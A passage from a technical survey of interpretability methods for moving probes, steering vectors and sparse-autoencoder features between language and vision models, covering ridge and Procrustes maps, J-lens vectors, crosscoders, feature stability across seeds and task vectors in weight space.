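Sadeghi and Becker moved directions between their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in all six ordered pairs. They fitted the maps on 12,800 anchor texts made from 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half. They did not use the truthfulness or sentiment texts for fitting. They then compared each moved direction with the receiving model's own direction.

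For probes, the table gives the share of above-chance AUROC that the moved direction kept. For example, if the model's own probe scored 0.96 and the moved probe scored 0.89, the share would be (0.89 − 0.5)/(0.96 − 0.5) ≈ 85%. For steering, it gives the effect of the moved mean difference as a share of the effect of the model's own mean difference, at the same level of side effects.

| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
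|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept a larger share than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases. However, the researchers had decided in advance to count a share of at least 80% as strong and one below 50% as weak. Nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between these thresholds. In two sentiment cases, both the probe and the steering vector transferred strongly. Only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma combined a strong probe with weak steering.

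The two percentages also measure different things. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a probe that is close to perfect can become much worse at separating the classes without losing much AUROC. When Sadeghi and Becker converted the scores to a measure of separation without this ceiling, the moved probes kept 65–79%. On this measure, probes did better than steering in nine cases, including all six for truthfulness.

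The maps are another source of loss. They explained 48–70% of the variance in held-out neutral text, but only 13–47% in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Some of the weakness in steering may come from fitting the maps on Wikipedia, and anchors closer to the subject might work better. The 12 cases are also far from independent, because they involve only three models. The results show fairly clearly that probes transfer between these models and that steering vectors transfer in part, but they are weaker evidence that probes transfer better than steering vectors.

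A moved direction can also work without pointing the same way as the receiving model's own, so a low cosine between the two doesn't show that the transfer failed. In ten cases, the cosine between the moved mean difference and the model's own was 0.53 to 0.81. For sentiment moved into Gemma, it was −0.17 from one source model and −0.02 from the other, yet steering still had 70–72% of the effect. Gemma's own mean difference for sentiment is a poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.63, so much of its length probably lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

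Sadeghi and Becker also moved the probes with a Procrustes map. It did about as well as the ridge map in ten cases, but sentiment probes moved into Gemma kept only 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% with the ridge map. They didn't use the Procrustes map for steering.

### Transfers within one family

Mapping between models of different sizes from one developer should be easier, because they usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data. Bello and colleagues fitted an affine map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of The Pile, a large public text collection, pairing layers at similar relative depth. They took directions from the small model for mentioning dogs, writing in French and writing in capital letters, and used them to steer the large one. In one example, the unsteered model continued a passage with a remark about a new religion, while the steered model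 wrote about a dog-catcher and a puppy at an obedience trial.

They also measured how far steering shifted the model between two answers to multiple-choice questions. On most tasks, the shifts produced by the moved vectors were highly correlated with those produced by the large model's own vectors, though the paper gives the correlations only as plots. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) had mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear one, so an affine map is not always enough.

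Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted the map without running any text through the models. A language model's output layer stores one vector for each token, called its *unembedding*. Two models with the same tokenizer have unembeddings for the same tokens, so each shared token can serve as an anchor. The researchers fitted a least-squares map to the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens and applied it to steering vectors from the hidden layers. They report that vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after being mapped from smaller Llama 3 models.

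They had first compared the similarities among 20,000 tokens in models of different sizes. The larger Llama 3 models store separate vectors for reading and writing tokens, and only the vectors for writing, the unembeddings, matched those of the other sizes well. The different sizes of Gemma 2 matched poorly, so models in the same family don't always match.

A map fitted at the output does not account for the layers between the steering vector and the output. This should matter less when steering near the end of a model, where little processing remains, than when steering in its early layers.

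### J-lens vectors

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, takes the remaining layers into account. Murphy and Brostow borrow it from Gurnee and colleagues, who used it on single models. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. The J-lens uses the Jacobian from a chosen layer ℓ to the last layer L. A change at one token can affect that token and all later ones, so it adds up these effects and averages the result over many texts and positions:

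J_ℓ = average over texts and positions p of Σ_{p′≥p} ∂h_{L,p′}/∂h_{ℓ,p}.

The *J-lens vector* of a word t is then

v_t = J_ℓᵀu_t,

where u_t is the word's unembedding, adjusted for the final normalization. If we add a small push δ at layer ℓ, the score of word t rises by about v_tᵀδ, ignoring changes in the normalization's scale. The J-lens vector is therefore the direction in which a push of a given length raises the word's score most.

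Suppose the word dog has the unembedding (1, 0). Raising the first coordinate at layer ℓ by 1 raises the first coordinate at the last layer by 1, and raising the second coordinate at layer ℓ by 1 raises that same last-layer coordinate by 2. The J-lens vector for dog is then (1, 2). A push of length 1 in this direction raises dog's score by √5, or about 2.24, while a push of the same length along the unembedding raises it by 1.

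This gives every single-token word a direction without any labelled texts, but it covers only concepts that have a suitable word. It can therefore supply a direction for "elephant" more easily than for the truthfulness of an answer.

A J-lens vector is a list of sensitivities, so when the coordinates change, it changes as a probe does. Steering with it would be arbitrary if a model's coordinates could stretch freely, but normalization allows them only to rotate and scale uniformly. Murphy and Brostow also fit their maps directly on pairs of J-lens vectors, so they don't need a reverse map.

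### Do the words have the same arrangement?

Before fitting any map, Murphy and Brostow compared the J-lens vectors of 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. They used a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. For pairs of models from different families, the average score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the models' depth. When they shuffled the words, the score was 0.002.

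Much of this agreement comes from the output layer, since unembeddings alone scored 0.64. The score was 0.57 when the researchers kept the trained unembeddings but randomized the weights of all earlier layers. Training those layers therefore raised the agreement by 0.21.

Shared word statistics could also explain the agreement, because all the models learned from text in which "dog" often occurs near "puppy". After Murphy and Brostow removed the similarities predicted by word co-occurrence and by GloVe vectors, the score was still 0.72. Plain activations agreed across models about as well as J-lens vectors did, with a score of 0.76, or 0.88 after limiting extreme values. The J-lens results are therefore useful mainly because they connect this shared arrangement to the models' outputs.

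### One rotation between language models

Murphy and Brostow then fitted a Procrustes map for each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. They fitted each map on the J-lens vectors of 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no word stem with them. The fit to the 6,000 words was good but not exact, scoring 0.77 on a measure where 1 is an exact rotation, compared with 0.40 for shuffled word pairs. The shuffled score is well above zero because even a rotation can partly fit the wrong pairs.

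To test a moved vector, they added it to the second model's activations and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. Adding the vector for "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburettor". They subtracted the average change for each vector and for each word, so that words that rise whichever vector is added didn't count. They then correlated the remaining changes with those produced by the second model's own vector for the same word. The whitened rotation in the table rescales each model's space to make its variance more even before rotating, then undoes the rescaling in the second model's space.

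| Depth | Rotation | Whitened rotation | Ridge map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 87% | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Shuffled rotations scored zero or below. The rotation reached 92% of the ridge map's score at both depths, but these scores are correlations, so the push wasn't necessarily 92% as strong. In the late layers, the rotation raised the target word's log-probability by 17.6, the same as the ridge map, while the second model's own vector raised it by 17.3. At 53% depth, the rotation made the target word the most likely prediction in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the ridge map and 98.2% for the second model's own vector.

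Murphy and Brostow conclude from the whitened rotation that ridge regression's gains come mainly from rescaling axes. But the combined map can still change angles, as with Shang and colleagues' whitened spaces.

The high correlations are also partly due to the test's design. When two models each used their own vector for the same word, the side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. A moved vector and the second model's own vector pass through the same later layers, which probably makes their side effects more alike. The experiment is good evidence that the moved vector works in the second model, but it doesn't show that the two models respond to "dog" in nearly the same way.

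In a rough check from the same experiment, a ridge map between unembeddings scored 0.68 at both depths in the table, measured against the second model's own unembedding for the word. At 20–33% depth, in a smaller set of models, it scored only 0.44–0.48, while maps between J-lens vectors scored 0.85–0.86. A map between unembeddings is therefore a reasonable shortcut from the middle of a model onwards, but a poor one in the early layers.

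Some concepts that interest researchers are traits or styles rather than words. Murphy and Brostow computed mean differences for seven character traits in four instruction-tuned models from different families. They moved these vectors between models with a rotation fitted on activations for 6,000 words, leaving out words related to the traits. On average, the moved vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors (95% interval 38% to 78%). This is close to the typical result for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, even though the anchors and maps were different. The result suggests that isolated words are good enough anchors to transfer part of a more abstract concept's effect.

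### From words to images

Qwen3-VL-2B turns a picture into a grid of patches, each with its own vector. Murphy and Brostow computed J-lens vectors for these patches by tracing the model's answers back to them. They fitted a rotation from the text-only Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-VL using 1,446 words. They subtracted Llama's vector for dog from its vector for elephant, rotated the difference, and added it to every patch of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL's answer changed from dog to elephant.

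Across four source models and 24 pairs of objects, this worked in 87% of tests. Qwen3-VL's own vectors worked in 99%, and the ridge map in 84%. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each map. At the lower strength that suited the ridge map, it did better, 85% to 72%. When a picture showed two dogs side by side, steering one half changed the answer for only that half in 92% of tests.

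The vector does more than insert a word into the answer. When a question about properties, such as whether the object had wheels, had different answers for the old and new objects, Qwen3-VL gave the new object's answer in 74% of cases, compared with 6% without steering. But the same vectors made it name the new object in 26% of tests on plain grey images, so part of the effect doesn't depend on seeing the old object. A rotation of GloVe vectors also worked in 51% of tests. General similarities among words can therefore account for a good part of the transfer, though not all of it.

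In the image generator SDXL, vectors moved from language models with a rotation changed the object in 55% of pictures. Vectors moved with a ridge map changed it in 66%, and SDXL's own vectors changed it in 89%. On a larger set of 229 objects, the success rate fell to 26% for the rotation and 32% for the ridge map.

SDXL and Qwen3-VL both learned from images paired with text, so their agreement with language models is not very surprising. Murphy and Brostow therefore also tested 19 image classifiers that learned only to assign each picture one of 1,000 numbered classes, without ever seeing the class names. They matched the numbers to words afterwards, using fewer than 600 class names to fit rotations and 120 others to test them.

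Transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of classifiers and language models, but it was weak. Vectors moved from language models into classifiers had 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and vectors moved the other way had 20% of the effect of the language models' own. In the classifiers, about two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all of its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The map seems to identify the right group of related concepts much more reliably than the exact concept, which fits the earlier evidence that image and text models agree better on broad categories than on fine distinctions.

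The rotation reached 84–85% of the ridge map's effect here too. Murphy and Brostow overstate this result when they conclude that nearly everything a linear map can transfer is rotational. With fewer than 600 anchors and vectors of up to several thousand numbers, a linear map can fit the anchors almost arbitrarily, so the ridge map needed a heavy penalty. For vectors carried into language models, the best penalty was close to the limit where ridge and Procrustes use the same matrix. More anchors might reveal a useful stretch or shear that these experiments could not detect.

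The method also failed for one kind of vision model. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels, so Murphy and Brostow added a simple linear classifier to each. The neighbour score between these models' J-lens vectors and those of language models was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 for the same networks with random weights. The trained models' plain activations scored 0.215, so they shared structure with language models that the J-lens didn't capture.

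Learning without labels does not by itself explain the failure. V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video, agreed with two supervised video models as well as those two agreed with each other. A rotation fitted on 139 actions steered 35 others in both directions, about as well as a ridge map. But V-JEPA 2 may have succeeded because its classifier was more elaborate than the DINO models', with four attention layers, or because it was compared with other video models rather than language models.

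## Matching features that were learned without labels

A researcher has to choose a concept before moving its probe or steering vector between models. A researcher who doesn't know which concepts matter in a new model can instead list each model's features without using labels, then match features between the lists. The comparison might also reveal concepts that only one model has, but it is difficult because the lists depend partly on chance.

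### Single neurons

The simplest list consists of a model's neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The best of many thousands of correlations can be fairly high by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly rotating the other model's layers. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlation, averaged across the other models, exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

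In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, passed the 0.5 threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and about 4% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but very few neurons matched even under conditions that favoured finding matches.

Those few universal neurons usually had clear roles. Some responded to a single word, and 18 of the 26 letters each had a universal neuron that responded to it. Others responded to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that such neurons appear early, that over 80% stay universal at later checkpoints, and that removing them raises the loss. But most neurons had no counterpart, perhaps because many respond to several unrelated things. Later work therefore turned to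 sparse autoencoders, which look for features that can be spread over many neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The vector z has one entry per feature, often tens of thousands, and σ makes most of them zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the few active directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². Some designs add an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. *TopK* autoencoders instead keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero.

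Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder can reconstruct it exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The L1 penalty is 7 for the first solution and 5 for the second, so training favours the second. Training needs no labels, so researchers find out afterwards what a feature means, usually by giving a language model the texts on which the feature is most active and asking for a description.

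Researchers pair features from different dictionaries in two main ways. If both dictionaries describe the same activation space, they compare decoder directions by their cosine. In a space of 768 dimensions, unrelated directions almost never have a cosine above 0.7, a common threshold for a match. Across models, this comparison is meaningless without a map between their activation spaces, so researchers run the same text through both models and correlate the features' activations. This is simplest when the models share a tokenizer.

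### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of the two autoencoders using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

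Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a different meaning and a cosine similarity of about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

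Even if two models were identical, a researcher who trained a separate autoencoder on each would find that only 42% of the features matched by this test. A 40% match between two different models therefore doesn't mean that 60% of their concepts differ.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) measured such a ceiling directly. They compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. For each Pythia feature, they found the highest activation correlation with any feature in the other dictionaries.

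| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoder's seed | 0.81 |
| The language model's seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from 1 appears even when both dictionaries describe the same model. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger than it appears in the table, because the Mamba model has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates for each match. The best Mamba match for a Pythia feature was usually at about the same relative depth, which supports the usual way of pairing layers.

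However, most features with near-perfect matches were simple ones that respond to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Any competent language model has to represent the current token, so the high average is weak evidence that two models share an abstract concept such as deception.

Dictionaries can also match simply because their autoencoders started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a popular public collection. They suspect this explains some earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers.

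### How much the unstable features matter

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should aim for consistency across seeds and can achieve it. With suitable design choices, the average similarity between matched features in their TopK autoencoders was 0.80. The share of features that pass a strict test can still be much lower, because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches.

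Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the features that fail to match. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the others, counting a match when the decoder cosine was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder.

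Unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Because they were active about 2.4 times less often than stable features, the researchers removed four times as many of them, and this still did less damage than removing stable ones. Their descriptions were mostly about word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. These results suggest that the average unstable feature matters little, but a feature for something rare and important could also have little effect on average loss.

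Some unstable features may be different descriptions of the same structure. Suppose a model uses every direction in a plane about equally, and an autoencoder has three features to cover the plane. It can use three directions 120° apart, or the same three rotated by 60°. The best cosine between the two sets is 0.5, so no feature matches, although both sets span the same plane. In a simulation with 20 true features in a plane, features of this kind reappeared in only about 25% of runs, while ordinary ones nearly always did.

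In GPT-2, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and their main directions in one run also described the unstable features of other runs well. But their effective dimension was still about 60% of the full space, and a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of an average vector's squared length. Better evidence comes from a linear classifier that learned to recognise unstable features in one dictionary and did almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explanation covers every unstable feature.

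### Making dictionaries more consistent

More training reduced the unstable share, but the share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The choice of autoencoder made a larger difference. The table shows Gerasimov and colleagues' results for designs with about 60 active features per token.

| Design | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
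| Hierarchical TopK | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. In this comparison, the designs that reconstruct activations better are also less stable.

Pooling features from several runs may avoid the trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and contained few unstable features, but building it required several training runs.

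Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. In Pythia-70M, the share of working features that appeared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering with the features that had usable descriptions succeeded in 13.0% of tests, up from 6.3%. But the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features working in the model they used for steering, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have much the same effect, but they didn't test this.

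Stability across seeds is also a useful check on automatic feature descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared across seeds, but the descriptions of those features could still score highly. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the feature.

### When one feature has no single partner

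Pairing features can miss a concept that both models represent if their dictionaries divide it differently. Suppose one dictionary has a feature for capital cities and the other has separate features for ten capitals, which are all rare and appear equally often. Each of the ten correlates with the general feature at only about 0.32, although together they match it perfectly.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) avoids this problem by predicting each concept in one vision model from all the activations of another, using a linear regression that favours few neurons. It also predicts the concept from its own model's activations, to show how well the regression could do if no information were missing. The method tests whether the second model contains the information, but it doesn't show that the second model represents the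 concept as a unit. A replacement test partly addresses this by putting the predicted values back into the first model and checking whether its classifications change.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether matched features are arranged the same way in different models. They paired features by activation correlation, then compared the decoder vectors with measures that ignore rotation, including RSA. In middle layers, the arrangements were much more similar under this pairing than when the same features were paired at random. For example, features that respond to emotion words had similar arrangements across models.

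These results apply only to a selected group of features. The researchers removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, and kept only pairs that had a word in common among their top five tokens. They also removed cases where several features had the same partner. Random pairing is a good control for chance, but it doesn't show how the discarded features are arranged.

### Training one dictionary on several models

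Researchers can avoid pairing altogether by training a dictionary on both models at once. A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds up the contributions of both models' encoders to get one set of feature activations:

z = σ(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b).

Separate decoders then reconstruct each model's activations from z. Every feature therefore has two directions, d_A in model A and d_B in model B, which can have different lengths. If d_B is zero, the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction of B. A natural test is the relative length

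r = ‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, while values near 0 and 1 suggest features specific to A and to B.

This test can wrongly label a shared feature as model-specific, because the training penalty shrinks the decoder lengths. Suppose a feature always has activation 1, its true contribution has length 1 in A and 0.2 in B, and the penalty is 0.5 times the sum of the two decoder lengths. For a true length a, training chooses the decoder length d that minimises (a − d)² + 0.5d. The solution is d = a − 0.25, or zero if a is less than 0.25. The learned lengths are 0.75 in A and 0 in B, so the feature looks specific to A although B also has it.

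The same penalty doesn't stop training from splitting one concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature with length 0.75 in each model incurs as much penalty as two separate features of length 0.75, and reconstructs the activations equally well. A TopK crosscoder discourages the split more, because the separate features take up two of its k places instead of one.

To catch these errors, we can test whether a supposedly A-only feature predicts what is missing from B's reconstruction, and whether it is active on the same texts as a supposedly B-only feature. Training again with another seed is also worthwhile, since one run can miss a feature by chance.

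Universal sparse autoencoders use the same idea but are trained differently. They compute feature activations from one model at a time and learn to reconstruct every model's activations from those features. They can therefore process a new text with only one of the models, whereas a crosscoder normally needs all of them.

### Translation and concept consistency

Crosscoders and universal autoencoders pursue different goals, according to Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. Let E_A and E_B be the encoders for two models, and D_A and D_B their decoders. For an input with activations x_A and x_B, the paper defines four properties:

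- Translation for individual inputs means that D_B(E_A(x_A)) is close to x_B.
- Translation in distribution means that the collection of translated vectors resembles the collection of B's real vectors, even if the individual inputs don't match.
- Concept consistency for individual inputs means that E_A(x_A) is close to E_B(x_B), so the same features are active in both models.
- Concept consistency in distribution means that the two collections of feature activations resemble each other.

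Translation can succeed without concept consistency because a large dictionary can often produce the same vector from different combinations of features. B's decoder may turn A's features into the right activation, even though B's own encoder encodes that activation with different features. Perfect concept consistency and perfect reconstruction would together guarantee translation, but training achieves both only approximately.

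The paper's benchmark, InterVenchA, scores the two goals separately. It measures how well translated activations match the real ones, and whether probes and edits built from dictionary features in one model work in another. The table gives results for the image models ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP. CoSAE, Dhimoila and colleagues' own method, trains for all four properties but uses matched inputs for only 1% of the data.

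| Method | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Crosscoder with both models' activations | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder with one model's activations | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Universal autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| CoSAE | 0.732 | 0.795 |

The crosscoder's concept consistency depends entirely on having both models available. It computes one set of feature activations for both, so the models agree by design. Its encoders do poorly when used alone, so a crosscoder is a poor tool for reading a shared feature from one model. CoSAE barely beats the best existing score for either goal, but it achieves both goals at once.

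CoSAE needed matched inputs. Its scores fell to 0.602 and 0.544 with 0.1% of the data paired, and to 0.143 and 0.000 when it was trained only on the two distributional properties. Requiring a vector to return to its starting point after being mapped to the other model and back didn't help, although vec2vec used a similar requirement successfully for text embeddings.

The combined scores need care because they can obscure a poor result on one measure. One version scored 0.524 for translation although its translated vectors explained none of the variance in the real ones, because probes and edits still transferred fairly well. The benchmark does capture similarities that people can see, at least for images. In a study with human participants, the odds of picking the matching feature from example images were 1.5 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for features with low ones.

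### Transferring a labelled dictionary

Labeling one dictionary carefully and reusing it also saves work. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) takes as its reference, or atlas, a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder whose features already have automatic descriptions. The method runs 500,000 text sequences through the atlas and a new model, and records each feature's highest activation in each sequence, so tokens don't need to be matched. It then fits a map between the two sets of activations. To find the concept of chess, for example, a user selects the atlas features described as being about chess, and the map turns them into a vector in the new model.

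A Procrustes map worked best overall. In tests on GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama, the moved vectors predicted which held-out texts activated an atlas feature, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. In a retrieval test on Llama, the method almost always ranked the correct neuron first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, compared with 0.03 for linear regression.

The retrieval test was easier than a search of the whole layer because it covered only 454 neurons that had passed a reliability check. The reported chance score of 0.015 is what we would expect from ranking just those 454. The queries came from texts written to match each neuron's description, so the test doesn't show that users can find a concept from the atlas labels alone.

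Puri and colleagues tested steering on ten concepts and used a language model to judge whether each output expressed the intended one. On a scale where 0 is no improvement and 100 means every output expresses the concept, steering scored 27 to 55 at single layers of Llama and 85 at several layers together. It scored about 24 in GPT-2 and Qwen, while random directions scored between 1 and 8. These figures use the best steering strength for each concept and don't count damage to the rest of the text.

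Linear regression's poor performance is surprising, since ridge maps moved probes and steering vectors at least as well as rotations in most earlier experiments. A shortage of texts is unlikely to be the reason, because more data made the regression's retrieval worse. One possible explanation is that the method uses the same moved vector for reading and steering, which is correct only if the map is a rotation.

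An atlas is also limited to the concepts in its dictionary. If another seed would have produced different features, the atlas will miss some of the new model's concepts by chance. Building the atlas from features that reappear across many seeds should reduce this problem, but it would probably leave out some rare features worth finding.

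## Finding a function in the weights of models fine-tuned from one base

The methods so far compare models through their activations, which show what a network represents. A network's computation depends on its weights, so finding a function eventually involves searching weight space. This is easiest among models fine-tuned from one base, because they all start with the same weights.

### What a shared base fixes

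Reordering a network's neurons changes the arrangement of its weights but not the function it computes, and fine-tuning is unlikely to cause such a reordering. In the earlier two-unit network, f(x) = 2·relu(x) + 3·relu(−x), the weights halfway between the two orderings output zero for every input. To swap the units, fine-tuning would have to pass through much worse weights to reach ones that are no better than the originals. Training normally takes small steps that lower the loss, so each neuron keeps its position, and each weight in one fine-tuned copy corresponds to the weight at the same position in another.

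Two models may not need to share a complete base. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) cites a finding by Frankle and colleagues that sharing a fairly short first stage of training is enough to make two models *linearly mode connected*. This means the models on the straight line between their weights perform about as well as the original two.

Sharing a base makes the raw weights of fine-tuned models comparable, but two models can have different weights and still compute the same function. This can happen because some symmetries, such as the rescaling of ReLU units, allow gradual change, and the weights can drift along them during fine-tuning.

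### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the change that fine-tuning makes a name. The *task vector* is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base.

Suppose the base is the network above, with weights (1, −1, 2, 3). Task A requires larger outputs for positive inputs, and fine-tuning on it gives (1, −1, 2.5, 3), so τ_A = (0, 0, 0.5, 0). Task B requires smaller outputs for negative inputs, and fine-tuning on it gives (1, −1, 2, 2), so τ_B = (0, 0, 0, −1). Adding both task vectors to the base gives (1, −1, 2.5, 2), which does both tasks. Subtracting τ_A from the base gives (1, −1, 1.5, 3), which produces smaller outputs for positive inputs, the opposite of task A.

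This arithmetic fails if the models start from different orderings. Suppose another team fine-tunes the reordered copy, (−1, 1, 3, 2), on task B. The unit for negative inputs comes first in this copy, so the team's task vector is (0, 0, −1, 0). Adding it to the original base gives (1, −1, 1, 3), which lowers the output for positive inputs instead of negative ones.

Task vectors can also interfere when the base is the same. If one task doubles the first unit's incoming weight and another doubles its outgoing weight, each change alone raises f(1) from 2 to 4. Together they raise it to 8, not the 6 we would get by adding their effects. The effects of task vectors add up only when the changes are small enough that the network responds almost linearly, or when they involve separate parts of the network.

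Interference can be severe in real models. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used task arithmetic to combine eight image classifiers, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. The combined model kept an average of 63.7% of the separate models' accuracy. It kept 97.5% for photographs of scenes but only 41.2% for house numbers.

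Task vectors may interfere partly because each one changes every weight, including many that its task doesn't need. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* searches for the weights that matter using a method called grafting. Grafting learns a mask γ of zeros and ones and builds the model θ_base + γ ⊙ τ, which takes the fine-tuned value where the mask is one and the base value elsewhere. In RoBERTa, a small English language model, 0.01% of the weights (about 12,000 of roughly 120 million) recovered 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on a standard set of language tasks.

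This search locates a skill very precisely in one model. But it looks for a set of weights sufficient for the skill, and other sets might work just as well, so a second model fine-tuned on the same task may not have its skill in the same 12,000 weights.

### Regions for datasets and tasks

In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) tested whether models with the same skill gather in one part of weight space. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 12 English classification datasets, using 20 seeds for each, then clustered the models into 12 groups by the cosine similarity of their task vectors. The groups matched the datasets with 98% accuracy.

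The result depended on comparing directions. Ordinary distances between the models gave no clear clusters, probably because weights grow during training whatever the data.

Models also clustered by task. Gueta and colleagues fine-tuned models on several datasets for each of three tasks, which were topic classification, sentiment, and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Sorting the models into three groups recovered the task with 90% accuracy. The amount of training data doesn't explain the clusters, because models still grouped by the kind of data they had learned from when the researchers varied the amount from 200 to 3,000 examples. However, models were close only if they had started from the same base.

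Other work uses fine-tuned weights to learn about their training data. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* reports that the weights contain information about the fine-tuning set even when all symmetric copies of a model are treated as one point. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* compares the weights of small add-ons that teach an image generator new styles. It notes that such comparisons assume the space of fine-tuned models is "smoothly structured and semantically meaningful".

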